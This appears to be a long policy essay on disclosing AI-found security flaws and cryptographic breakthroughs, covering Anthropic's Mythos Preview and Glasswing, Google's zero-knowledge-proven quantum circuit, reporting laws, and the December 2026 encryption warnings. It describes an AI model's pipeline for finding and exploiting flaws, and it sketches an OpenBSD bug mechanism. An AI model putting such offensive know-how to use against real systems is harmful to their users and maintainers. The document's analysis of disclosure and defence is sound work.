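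## Warning defenders without publishing the method

Someone who holds a secret breakthrough can tell defenders that an attack is possible while keeping the instructions from everyone else. People who find software flaws have done something similar for decades. In 2026 Anthropic tried this with a model that was unusually good at finding such flaws, and Google tried it by proving that it had a more efficient way to break a common kind of encryption, without revealing the method.

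### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security specialists usually report a vulnerability privately, wait for it to be repaired, and then publish it. They call this *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (CVD). CERT/CC, which has coordinated such disclosures since 1988, describes the process in its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a typical timetable. Maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before Anthropic publishes it, and can ask for another 14 if they are making progress. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the target for a fix drops to seven days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

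Warning defenders privately works when the finder knows whom to tell, that person can repair the flaw, and users install the repair before attackers work out what it fixed. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists situations that cause trouble. For example, unknown companies may have built the faulty component into their products, so nobody can warn them privately. A second person may report the flaw while it is still secret, which suggests that attackers could find it too.

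Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. They then have about a 6% chance of finding it during a three-month wait. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to about 49%, and a long wait is hard to justify unless the repair takes that long.

Some maintainers think AI has already changed the odds this much. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) said the large projects he helps coordinate had processes "bursting at the seams" with reports. He had written earlier that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop keeping such reports secret. Coopersmith (2026) replied in the same discussion that other maintainers, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. The Decoder reports a similar argument for shorter deadlines, partly because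 AI can turn a patch into a working attack in about 30 minutes.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how the company tested it. The testers put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it work alone. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. The testers then gave different files to different copies of the model, so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw, and had another copy check the results.

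The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD didn't check where a reported piece began. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat the number as both too low and too high. It would then crash trying to add an entry to a list it had just emptied.

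A thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen other findings for less than $20,000, which a criminal gang could afford if it had the model.

Turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate skill, and it improved much more. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

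Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Other developers were pursuing the same improvements, so they could expect to reach the skill without learning anything about Mythos Preview.

The company was testing its own product, but there is some independent evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model outperformed earlier models but couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. By late May it had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

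### Who received access and what they fixed

Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

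Companies that controlled their own code made quick progress. In about a month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was slower to repair. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The company noted that most of the 90-day period remained and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so much of the difficulty was in checking reports and finding someone with time to do the work.

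The backlog then grew. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's totals with the company's ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported Garrity's update two months later. The table also uses the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) publishes its totals.

| | Early September | 2 November |
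|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's total | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |

Between those dates, the models found 57 new possible flaws for each new patch in Anthropic's total. The large difference between the two patch counts remains partly unexplained. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts any patch that follows a report, and maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

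Many of the reports were less useful than the early announcements suggested. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, said in November that he had received 45 reports and examined 34. Of those 34, he said, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed vulnerabilities of low severity.

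Anthropic says outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This is consistent with Stenberg's experience, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without this review. Many maintainers had agreed to receive unchecked reports, but someone still had to check them. Maintainers learned about flaws earlier through Glasswing, which reduces *L* in the exposure formula. But the reports came faster than some maintainers could handle them, which may have increased *D*, the time they needed to finish a repair.

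### How long the head start lasted

Carlini and colleagues hoped that defenders would have time to secure important systems before similar models became widely available, the kind of adaptation buffer Toner described. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The UK institute had already concluded in April that such models would probably follow soon, according to The Decoder.

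Competitors may have had part of the capability sooner. OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July, three months after Anthropic's announcement, and by November OpenAI was limiting its own cybersecurity model to vetted users. Neither fact proves that an OpenAI model equalled Mythos Preview on the same tests, so the exact date when another developer caught up is unknown. The date when criminals first had a comparable model is also unknown, and it matters more to most defenders.

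Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) disputes that there was much of a lead, calling the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true". Anthropic also acknowledged that many public models could find large numbers of flaws. Its strongest evidence was about turning flaws into attacks, so Mythos Preview could have been far ahead at that without being far ahead at finding them.

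Other researchers independently found some of the same flaws. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. By September, Garrity had counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before they received Anthropic's reports. Attackers might find others during the months that Anthropic's findings wait for review.

### Who was left out

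About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A small software project could receive a report about its code without being able to run the model. In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that open-source maintainers could ask to use, which gave them more control but still left them to sort through the findings.

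The eleven outside launch partners were all based in the US, and none was a foreign government. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the Dutch government raised concerns in May about the model's ability to build complete attacks. Anthropic was then planning to work with US and allied governments on expansion, and had only recently allowed partners to share their findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers.

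When the US government lifted its June export ban, Anthropic restored access to the newer Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, according to the update history on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

Some sceptics also considered it a marketing strategy to describe a model as too dangerous to release, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Schneier on Security called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

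Restricting a model can protect people and also make the model look impressive. The independent tests and the Firefox repairs show that Mythos Preview was useful, but the claim of "thousands of serious flaws" promoted it much better than the later patch count did.

Anthropic partly answered the demand for detail by publishing a *hash* of each finding in the ledger. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and recovering the text from the hash is practically impossible. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the company hasn't changed the report since publishing the hash. But a matching hash doesn't show that the report is correct. By November Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 ledger entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, so more than a quarter did not represent a new flaw.

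### Google's hidden quantum circuit

Google went further than publishing a hash by proving that a secret result passed a test. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, another kind of public-key encryption, which Bitcoin and many other systems use for digital signatures. A key's owner starts with a fixed point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times. Anyone can see the resulting point, but an ordinary computer can't work out the secret number in a practical amount of time. A large quantum computer could work it out with Shor's method.

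In March 2026 Google's researchers estimated that breaking the 256-bit curve used by Bitcoin would take at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is one that works reliably because many physical qubits correct its errors, and a Toffoli gate is one of the basic operations that make such a calculation demanding. With 1,450 logical qubits, the number of gates would fall to 70 million. No quantum computer of the necessary size exists, but Google estimated that an early one could find a key in as little as nine minutes.

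The saving came from a better *circuit*, the list of operations that adds points on the curve. Google had previously published its research on breaking encryption in full, according to Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto*, whose publisher supplied the proof software. This time it withheld the circuit for fear that attackers would use it. It instead published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In outline, the proof works like this:

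1. Google writes a public checking program. The program measures a circuit's size and tests whether it adds points correctly.
2. Google runs the program privately on its secret circuit. The program uses a hash to choose the test inputs, so Google can't simply pick easy ones.
3. The proof software turns the whole calculation into a short proof that the program ran correctly and that the circuit passed.
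4. Anyone can check the short proof without seeing the circuit.

Symbolic Software (2026) explains that the test used 9,024 inputs. An ordinary computer can run the test because it can simulate this type of circuit. A circuit that gave wrong answers for one input in a hundred would have about a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of passing, but one that was wrong for one input in ten thousand would pass about 41% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the circuit works for nearly all inputs, but not that it works for all of them. It also covers only the point addition, so readers still have to check Google's published reasoning about the rest of the attack.

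A flaw in the checking program can undermine the proof completely. On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's figures, although the company had no better circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited several mistakes in Google's code. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But anyone who trusted the original proof without examining the program had less assurance than the mathematics seemed to offer.

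The secret circuit would have been of little use to most defenders. A bank can't repair an elliptic curve, but it can replace it with post-quantum cryptography, and for that it needs to know how urgent the threat is. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that the company wanted to avoid needless panic. Google explained which parts of cryptocurrencies were not at risk and gave outsiders a way to check its claim.

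The announced size also gave attackers a target to beat. CERT/CC warns of the same problem with ordinary software, since knowing that a component has a flaw can be enough for a determined person to find it.

By 2 June, about two months after the announcement, others had reproduced and improved the hidden circuits, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). They might have found the method without the announcement, so it isn't clear how much the announcement helped them. Such a short delay did no obvious harm because nobody had a machine that could run the circuits, but it would have been poor protection if such machines had existed.

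The same technique could help an AI company show that it had a serious attack on a particular program, since a computer can check whether an input takes control of that program. It would be much harder to use the technique to show that a model can persuade people or help design a pathogen, because no short program can safely test for those abilities.

### Legal duties to report

Glasswing and Google's announcement both depended on a company choosing to disclose that it had a breakthrough. California, New York and the European Union require or encourage some reporting to governments, but their rules differ in whether they cover internal models.

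| Rule | Who reports | What and when | To whom | A model that is never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Covered |
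| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents can count if the developer builds or runs the model partly in New York |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | A safety report around the time of release, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Mostly not covered |

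California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, comes closest to a duty to warn. It requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and large developers must explain publicly how they manage risks from internal use.

Even so, a developer could have a major breakthrough without having to report it. The California law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its section on cyberattacks covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker find thousands of flaws might not meet that definition, although it would matter a great deal to the people maintaining the software.

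The three-month schedule can also be slow, since a company that discovers a dangerous capability the day after sending its summary may not have to mention it for another three months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after about a month of the testing that Carlini and colleagues describe. The state keeps the reports confidential and can share them with other officials, but the law doesn't require it to warn a hospital or software maintainer.

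New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, and it also requires developers' safety plans to address internal use. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's, which helps after an incident, but a model that is working safely and as intended may never cause one.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must consider risks before they release a model. The Act's main duties apply once a company puts a model on the European market, so a company that keeps a model only for internal research can largely avoid them. EU law also requires a developer to notify officials within two weeks of learning that a model meant for that market will cross the computing threshold. Officials learn from this notice that the model is large, but not what it can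 do.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine a model long before its release and see whether the company was progressing faster than the public trend suggested.

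Evaluators would help outside defenders only if they were allowed to warn someone outside the company. An evaluator who reports privately to the company's managers may make the model safer without warning defenders such as hospitals. A company could also limit what evaluators see or end the arrangement if no law or contract prevented it, and no law backs the two pledges.

Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the audits. The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they can cover unreleased models.

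But the accord is mainly about whether companies control their models. An auditor could find that a company's controls work perfectly, yet have no duty to tell software maintainers that the company's model has found a new kind of attack. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, can demand documents and testimony in its separate investigation of AI companies, but this investigates past conduct and doesn't give defenders regular warnings.

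The companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, there were therefore no audit results by which to judge the accord.

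An earlier presidential order, from June, set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release. These reviews could warn officials about a model before customers get it, but a company could keep its best model internal and never reach the review stage.

### Leaks, favouritism and hostile holders

A private warning is useful only while the people who receive it keep it private and use it for defence. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it, as assumed earlier, the chance of a leak would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. A company can cut off a partner's access to its model but can't take back a list of flaws the partner has already copied.

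Recipients might also profit from the news. Someone who knew about Google's circuit before the announcement could have bet that Bitcoin's price would fall. A partner with access to a model like Mythos Preview could look for flaws in a competitor's software, although contracts and monitoring might deter this.

Even honest defenders reveal information when they release a patch, because attackers can see which code has changed. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch gives attackers a "complete blueprint" for an attack. Organisations that install patches slowly may therefore be in more danger just after a patch is released than before.

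Anthropic's backlog is another risk. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had gone through this review. Some of the other 4,147 may have been duplicates or have reached maintainers another way. A thief who stole the rest would have a list of flaws that the maintainers didn't know about.

The holder also decides whom to warn. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people depend on, and estimated that an attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to use limited places, but it leaves out a small hospital with unusual software, for example. Several of the launch partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, were also investors in Anthropic. Their products are so widely used that they would belong on almost any such list, but outsiders had no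 formal way to challenge Anthropic's choices.

A government could keep a list of organisations that companies must warn. Officials would then have to decide how to treat foreign defenders, and they might want to keep some flaws secret for their own spies. Sharing the decision among several bodies, including some outside the company and the government, would reduce this risk, but more people could then leak the information.

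None of these arrangements binds a hostile state, but friendly holders can help by finding and fixing the flaws it would use. Suppose a rival's model finds 100 flaws, and Anthropic has also reported 70 of them. If maintainers have patched only one in eight of the reported flaws, as in November, the rival can still use about 91. Patching all 70 would leave it with 30.

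## Undisclosed AI findings about encryption in late 2026

The December 2026 warning about encryption is close to a real test of the argument. American AI companies had made discoveries that mattered to defenders, told the government privately and kept the details from everyone else. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published separate encryption findings in full, and many people confused the two.

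### What encryption rests on

Public-key encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. In RSA, the calculation is multiplying two prime numbers. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but someone given only 3,233 has to search for the two primes. RSA keys today commonly use a 617-digit number, and whoever finds its two prime factors can work out the private key.

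Google's hidden circuit targets elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the private key is the number of times the owner has added a point on a curve to itself. For a 256-bit curve, the best public method for an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to recover that number, or about ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

Such estimates assume that the attacker uses the best published method, but nobody has proved that a faster one can't exist. If someone found a method that took 2⁶⁴ steps, the same machine would finish in 18 seconds, so a mathematical advance can break encryption without a new machine.

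Better factoring methods have already weakened RSA to some extent. When *Scientific American* described the system in 1977, it challenged readers to factor a 129-digit number, and Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. A team using volunteers' computers factored the challenge number in 1994 after about eight months. Computers were much faster by then, but mathematicians had also found better methods.

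A large quantum computer would break both systems with Shor's algorithm, but existing ones are nowhere near able to do this. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15. But Cloudflare warned against waiting until quantum computers overtake ordinary ones at factoring, because even by conservative estimates they would break real keys less than three years later.

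The main replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem is easier to see as algebra. Suppose the secret is two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the public key contains two equations:

3*x* + 5*y* = 31

2*x* + 7*y* = 28

School algebra gives *x* = 7 and *y* = 2. If the owner shifts each right-hand side by one before publishing it, to 32 and 27, the same algebra gives about 8.1 and 1.5 instead of the secret. With two unknowns, an attacker could try every small correction, but real systems have hundreds of unknowns, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. Finding the secret then amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position, and no known method does this quickly.

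The equations need a lot of numbers, so designers often fill them in from a repeating pattern. Cryptographers call lattices built this way *structured*. The new US standards that use them are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. In these standards, 256 numbers can stand in for a block of 65,536. This makes keys much smaller, but the pattern might also help an attacker.

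### Attacks, proofs and rumours

Publishing an attack is safest when nobody uses the system yet. In July 2026 Anthropic reportedly published attacks on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for standardisation, and on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that encrypts much internet traffic. HAWK reportedly left the standards process before anyone had deployed it, so defenders had nothing to replace and there was little reason to keep the attack secret.

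In the autumn, AI systems also began to settle famous problems in the mathematics behind computing. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, followed the results on his blog. In October OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Later that month one of its models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any computer needs to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle. In November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson had helped pose in 2009.

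Some of these proofs have been checked more thoroughly than others. Many come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean confirms that the proof establishes a formal statement of the result, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. If a paper claims an attack on every lattice of some type, but the formal statement covers only a few of them, Lean can accept the proof even though it doesn't establish the paper's claim.

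Aaronson believed the proof of his conjecture partly because of Lean and partly because human experts had read and understood it. Specialists had studied the Unique Games proof closely by late October, but one of them still titled a lecture on it "Proved (!!?)". Anthropic's lattice results had received less human checking when they appeared at the end of November. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs, and that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

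People could misread even a published result. The proof of Aaronson's conjecture rules out one kind of advantage for quantum computers that Aaronson had never expected to exist. A computer scientist with 137,000 followers on X announced that the proof killed "the dream of quantum supremacy", then partly corrected himself. Aaronson pointed out that it had no effect on Shor's method.

Anthropic shared its lattice results with several cryptographers on 16 November. Martin recounts that rumours grew over the next two weeks, including false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, founder of Symbolic Software, posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it didn't concern RSA. Bitcoin fell on the rumours, according to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026). The site, which is not a strong source, also reports that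 a leading computer scientist warned at the time that AI laboratories were withholding "bombshells" that could break encryption worldwide.

An ordinary company could do very little with any of this. After a month in which AI had settled problems that experts had worked on for years, the idea that RSA had been broken was no longer absurd, and nobody outside a small group could check whether it was true.

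### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic released four papers on 30 November. One contained a quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three supported the security of lattice encryption. An internal research version of Claude had found the results.

The cryptographers who had seen the results early formed a panel and published the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. They reported that the attack was a real theoretical advance, but that using it against the new standards would take vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which were themselves far from practical.

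Both findings can be true because the advance concerns how fast the required computation grows. For the best older attacks, the computation multiplies by roughly the same factor each time the grid grows by a fixed amount. For the new attack, it grows much more slowly but starts from an enormous amount. The formulas below are invented. They set the computation at 2 to the power *n*/2 for the older attacks and *n* to the power 16 log₂ *n* for the new one, where *n* is the size of each structured block.

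| Block size (*n*) | Steps with the older attack | Steps with the newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The newer attack is much faster than the older one in the lower rows, but neither is practical there. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are in the top row. They fix the block size at 256 and reach higher security by using more blocks, whereas Anthropic's speed-up depends on the blocks getting larger.

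The group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the real standards. If every atom in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰) were a computer that had performed 10²⁰ operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed less than one part in 10¹⁸³ of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Computer scientists call algorithms this impractical "galactic".

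The group expected researchers to improve the attack soon. Improvements in this field can be large, but even halving the exponent three times would only bring 2¹⁰⁰⁰ down to 2¹²⁵, which is still about the level of difficulty that designers aim for. IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of the group, also expected progress but thought the gap remained very large, Free Press Journal reports.

Anthropic also found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The group took this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. This helps defenders, who can choose an unstructured system if they're willing to accept larger keys. Other researchers had already used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices slightly faster on ordinary computers.

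The group advised continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because breaking older systems takes far fewer quantum resources than carrying out the new attack. It also encouraged *hybrids*, which combine two schemes built on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If the two schemes had 10% and 5% chances of failing over some period, and the failures were independent, the hybrid would have a 0.5% chance of failing. Websites that use ML-KEM typically already pair it with an older algorithm.

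### The warning of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA published a warning to operators of national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks. It wrote that the companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

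The two sentences can both be true. The first is about networks whose secrets must last for decades, where even a distant break matters because spies can store traffic now and decrypt it later. The second is about everyone, and it rules out only a threat that is both "immediate and widespread". The threat could still be immediate for a few systems, or widespread but years away. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* paraphrased the agencies as saying that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, which is a stronger claim than they made.

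The agencies didn't name the companies, the affected systems or the discoveries in their joint statement. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies expected the capabilities to spread to criminals and hostile states, and wanted to strengthen digital infrastructure before then. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for the most advanced AI. The agencies also promised to give owners of critical infrastructure the information they need to upgrade, but set no timetable.

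The NSA's own advisory was much more specific about what to do than about why. It told operators to list where they use encryption, modernise the certificates that computers use to identify themselves, and update software and firmware. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, operators should isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately.

A US official said that the warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, the Hindustan Times reports. Cloudflare's Matthew Prince, who had been at a briefing, also called the papers a separate matter. Many people assumed that the warning was about the papers because of the timing. Polymarket, a betting site, posted that the NSA had acted "following Anthropic's recent cryptographic discoveries".

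This was a harmful mistake for a defender to make. The older systems and their replacements rest on different mathematics, so whether to switch or wait depends on which of them has the weakness. Someone who thought the NSA was alarmed about lattices might have put off switching to them, when the agency wanted them to switch. The NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged, but a busy administrator who hadn't read it wouldn't have known that.

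### Guessing what the companies had found

In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, offered two possible explanations for the guidance. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack RSA or elliptic curves, or the NSA was broadly worried about the lattice result. The US official's remark counts against the second explanation. The first fits the little that is public, but a better quantum attack on the same systems would fit too.

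According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. 256-bit elliptic curves fit that description. The NSA didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. It doesn't currently approve any of them for national security systems, so the instruction may only repeat existing policy.

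The NSA's advice on key sizes is further evidence against a complete collapse of RSA. The agency suggested 3,072-bit RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that operators can't upgrade yet. By the usual estimates, breaking such a key takes about 65,000 times as much work as breaking a 2,048-bit key. An agency that knew a very fast way to factor both would be unlikely to recommend the larger one. But the advice would still make sense if factoring had improved only modestly, so it is evidence against only the worst case. It could also be a standard recommendation that nobody revised.

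Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Kobeissi was more cautious in Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, where he describes broken 256-bit curves as a hypothesis and says the NSA's warning strengthens the case for moving faster but "does not justify panic". Prince knew something he couldn't share, while Kobeissi was judging from the public evidence.

Not knowing which kind of encryption is affected can delay the replacement of vulnerable systems by months. A hypothetical bank has 60 systems that use elliptic curves and 40 that use RSA, and it can replace ten a month. It can replace all the vulnerable systems in six months if it knows that only elliptic curves are affected, or in four if it knows that only RSA is. If it doesn't know which is affected and replaces the two kinds in a mixed order, some vulnerable systems will still be in use in the tenth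 month, leaving them exposed four to six months longer.

It creates no extra work for the bank, because all 100 systems need replacing before quantum computers arrive. Defenders could therefore act sensibly on a vague warning, which they couldn't do if each possible threat needed a different repair.

### How well the secrets held

Premise 1 is that an actor can make a large advance and hide it. Both episodes in this story support a weak version of the premise.

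The contents of Anthropic's papers stayed within a small group for two weeks, but rumours of their existence were already building around the time the company first shared them. Aaronson knew about the proof of his conjecture several weeks before it was announced and kept it secret. Mathematicians can evidently keep a result quiet for a few weeks when a company asks, but neither case shows that they could do it for a year, let alone for the years that GCHQ kept its lead.

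The companies and the agencies have not revealed when the undisclosed discoveries were made, and no outsider had publicly identified them by the first days of December. They might have been weeks or many months old when the government announced their existence. Without the date, defenders can't tell how much warning time they lost before 2 December or how long a rival has had to make the same discoveries.

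The NSA revealed that more than one company had disclosed discoveries. If two companies found the same weakness independently, others with similar models would probably find it soon. If they found different weaknesses, AI may have become good enough at mathematics to find many. In either case, the method may not stay secret for long, and a rival state with a comparable internal model could already have it.

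Aaronson had predicted some of this secrecy. At the end of 2025, he warned that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break real encryption, for fear of helping adversaries. Cloudflare (2026) quoted him in April, a week after Google withheld its quantum circuit, and concluded that the point had passed. Oratomic had also deliberately left out crucial details when it published the design that needs only about 10,000 qubits. In three successive cases, ending with the December warning, the people who knew most about an attack on RSA or elliptic curves practiced method secrecy: they told the public that the attack existed but withheld how it worked. Google and Oratomic did provide numbers that defenders could plan around, but the December warning included none.

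The December warning also involved some capability secrecy, because defenders couldn't tell whether the discoveries affected all keys or only short ones, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

### What defenders did with the warning

Cloudflare's response is the best evidence for premise 2, that defenders who know of an advance prepare better. The company has moved its deadline twice in 2026, each time after an announcement that left out the method. In April, after the announcements from Google and Oratomic, it set a target of 2029 to complete its switch to post-quantum security. In December, it moved the target up to 2027, with most critical systems due by the end of March.

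The briefing probably influenced the second change more than the public warning did, since Prince attributed the change to "new information". A hospital that read only the NSA's statement didn't have that information. It could still learn something if it was watching Cloudflare, because a company is unlikely to suddenly cut two years from its schedule just for show.

The public warning also arrived after much of the easier work was done. In October 2025 a majority of the traffic that people send through Cloudflare already used post-quantum encryption, and by April 2026 more than 65% did. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* gives a figure of 73% of browser connections in December. Browser makers and Cloudflare could achieve this with software updates, and public standards and forecasts about quantum computers were enough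 to persuade them without a secret discovery.

Only 18% of *origin servers*, the machines behind Cloudflare that host websites, support post-quantum encryption. A patient's connection may be protected as far as Cloudflare but use older encryption from there to the hospital. Owners have to upgrade these servers themselves, industries such as healthcare and aviation are slow to change, and the people with the most work left were not briefed.

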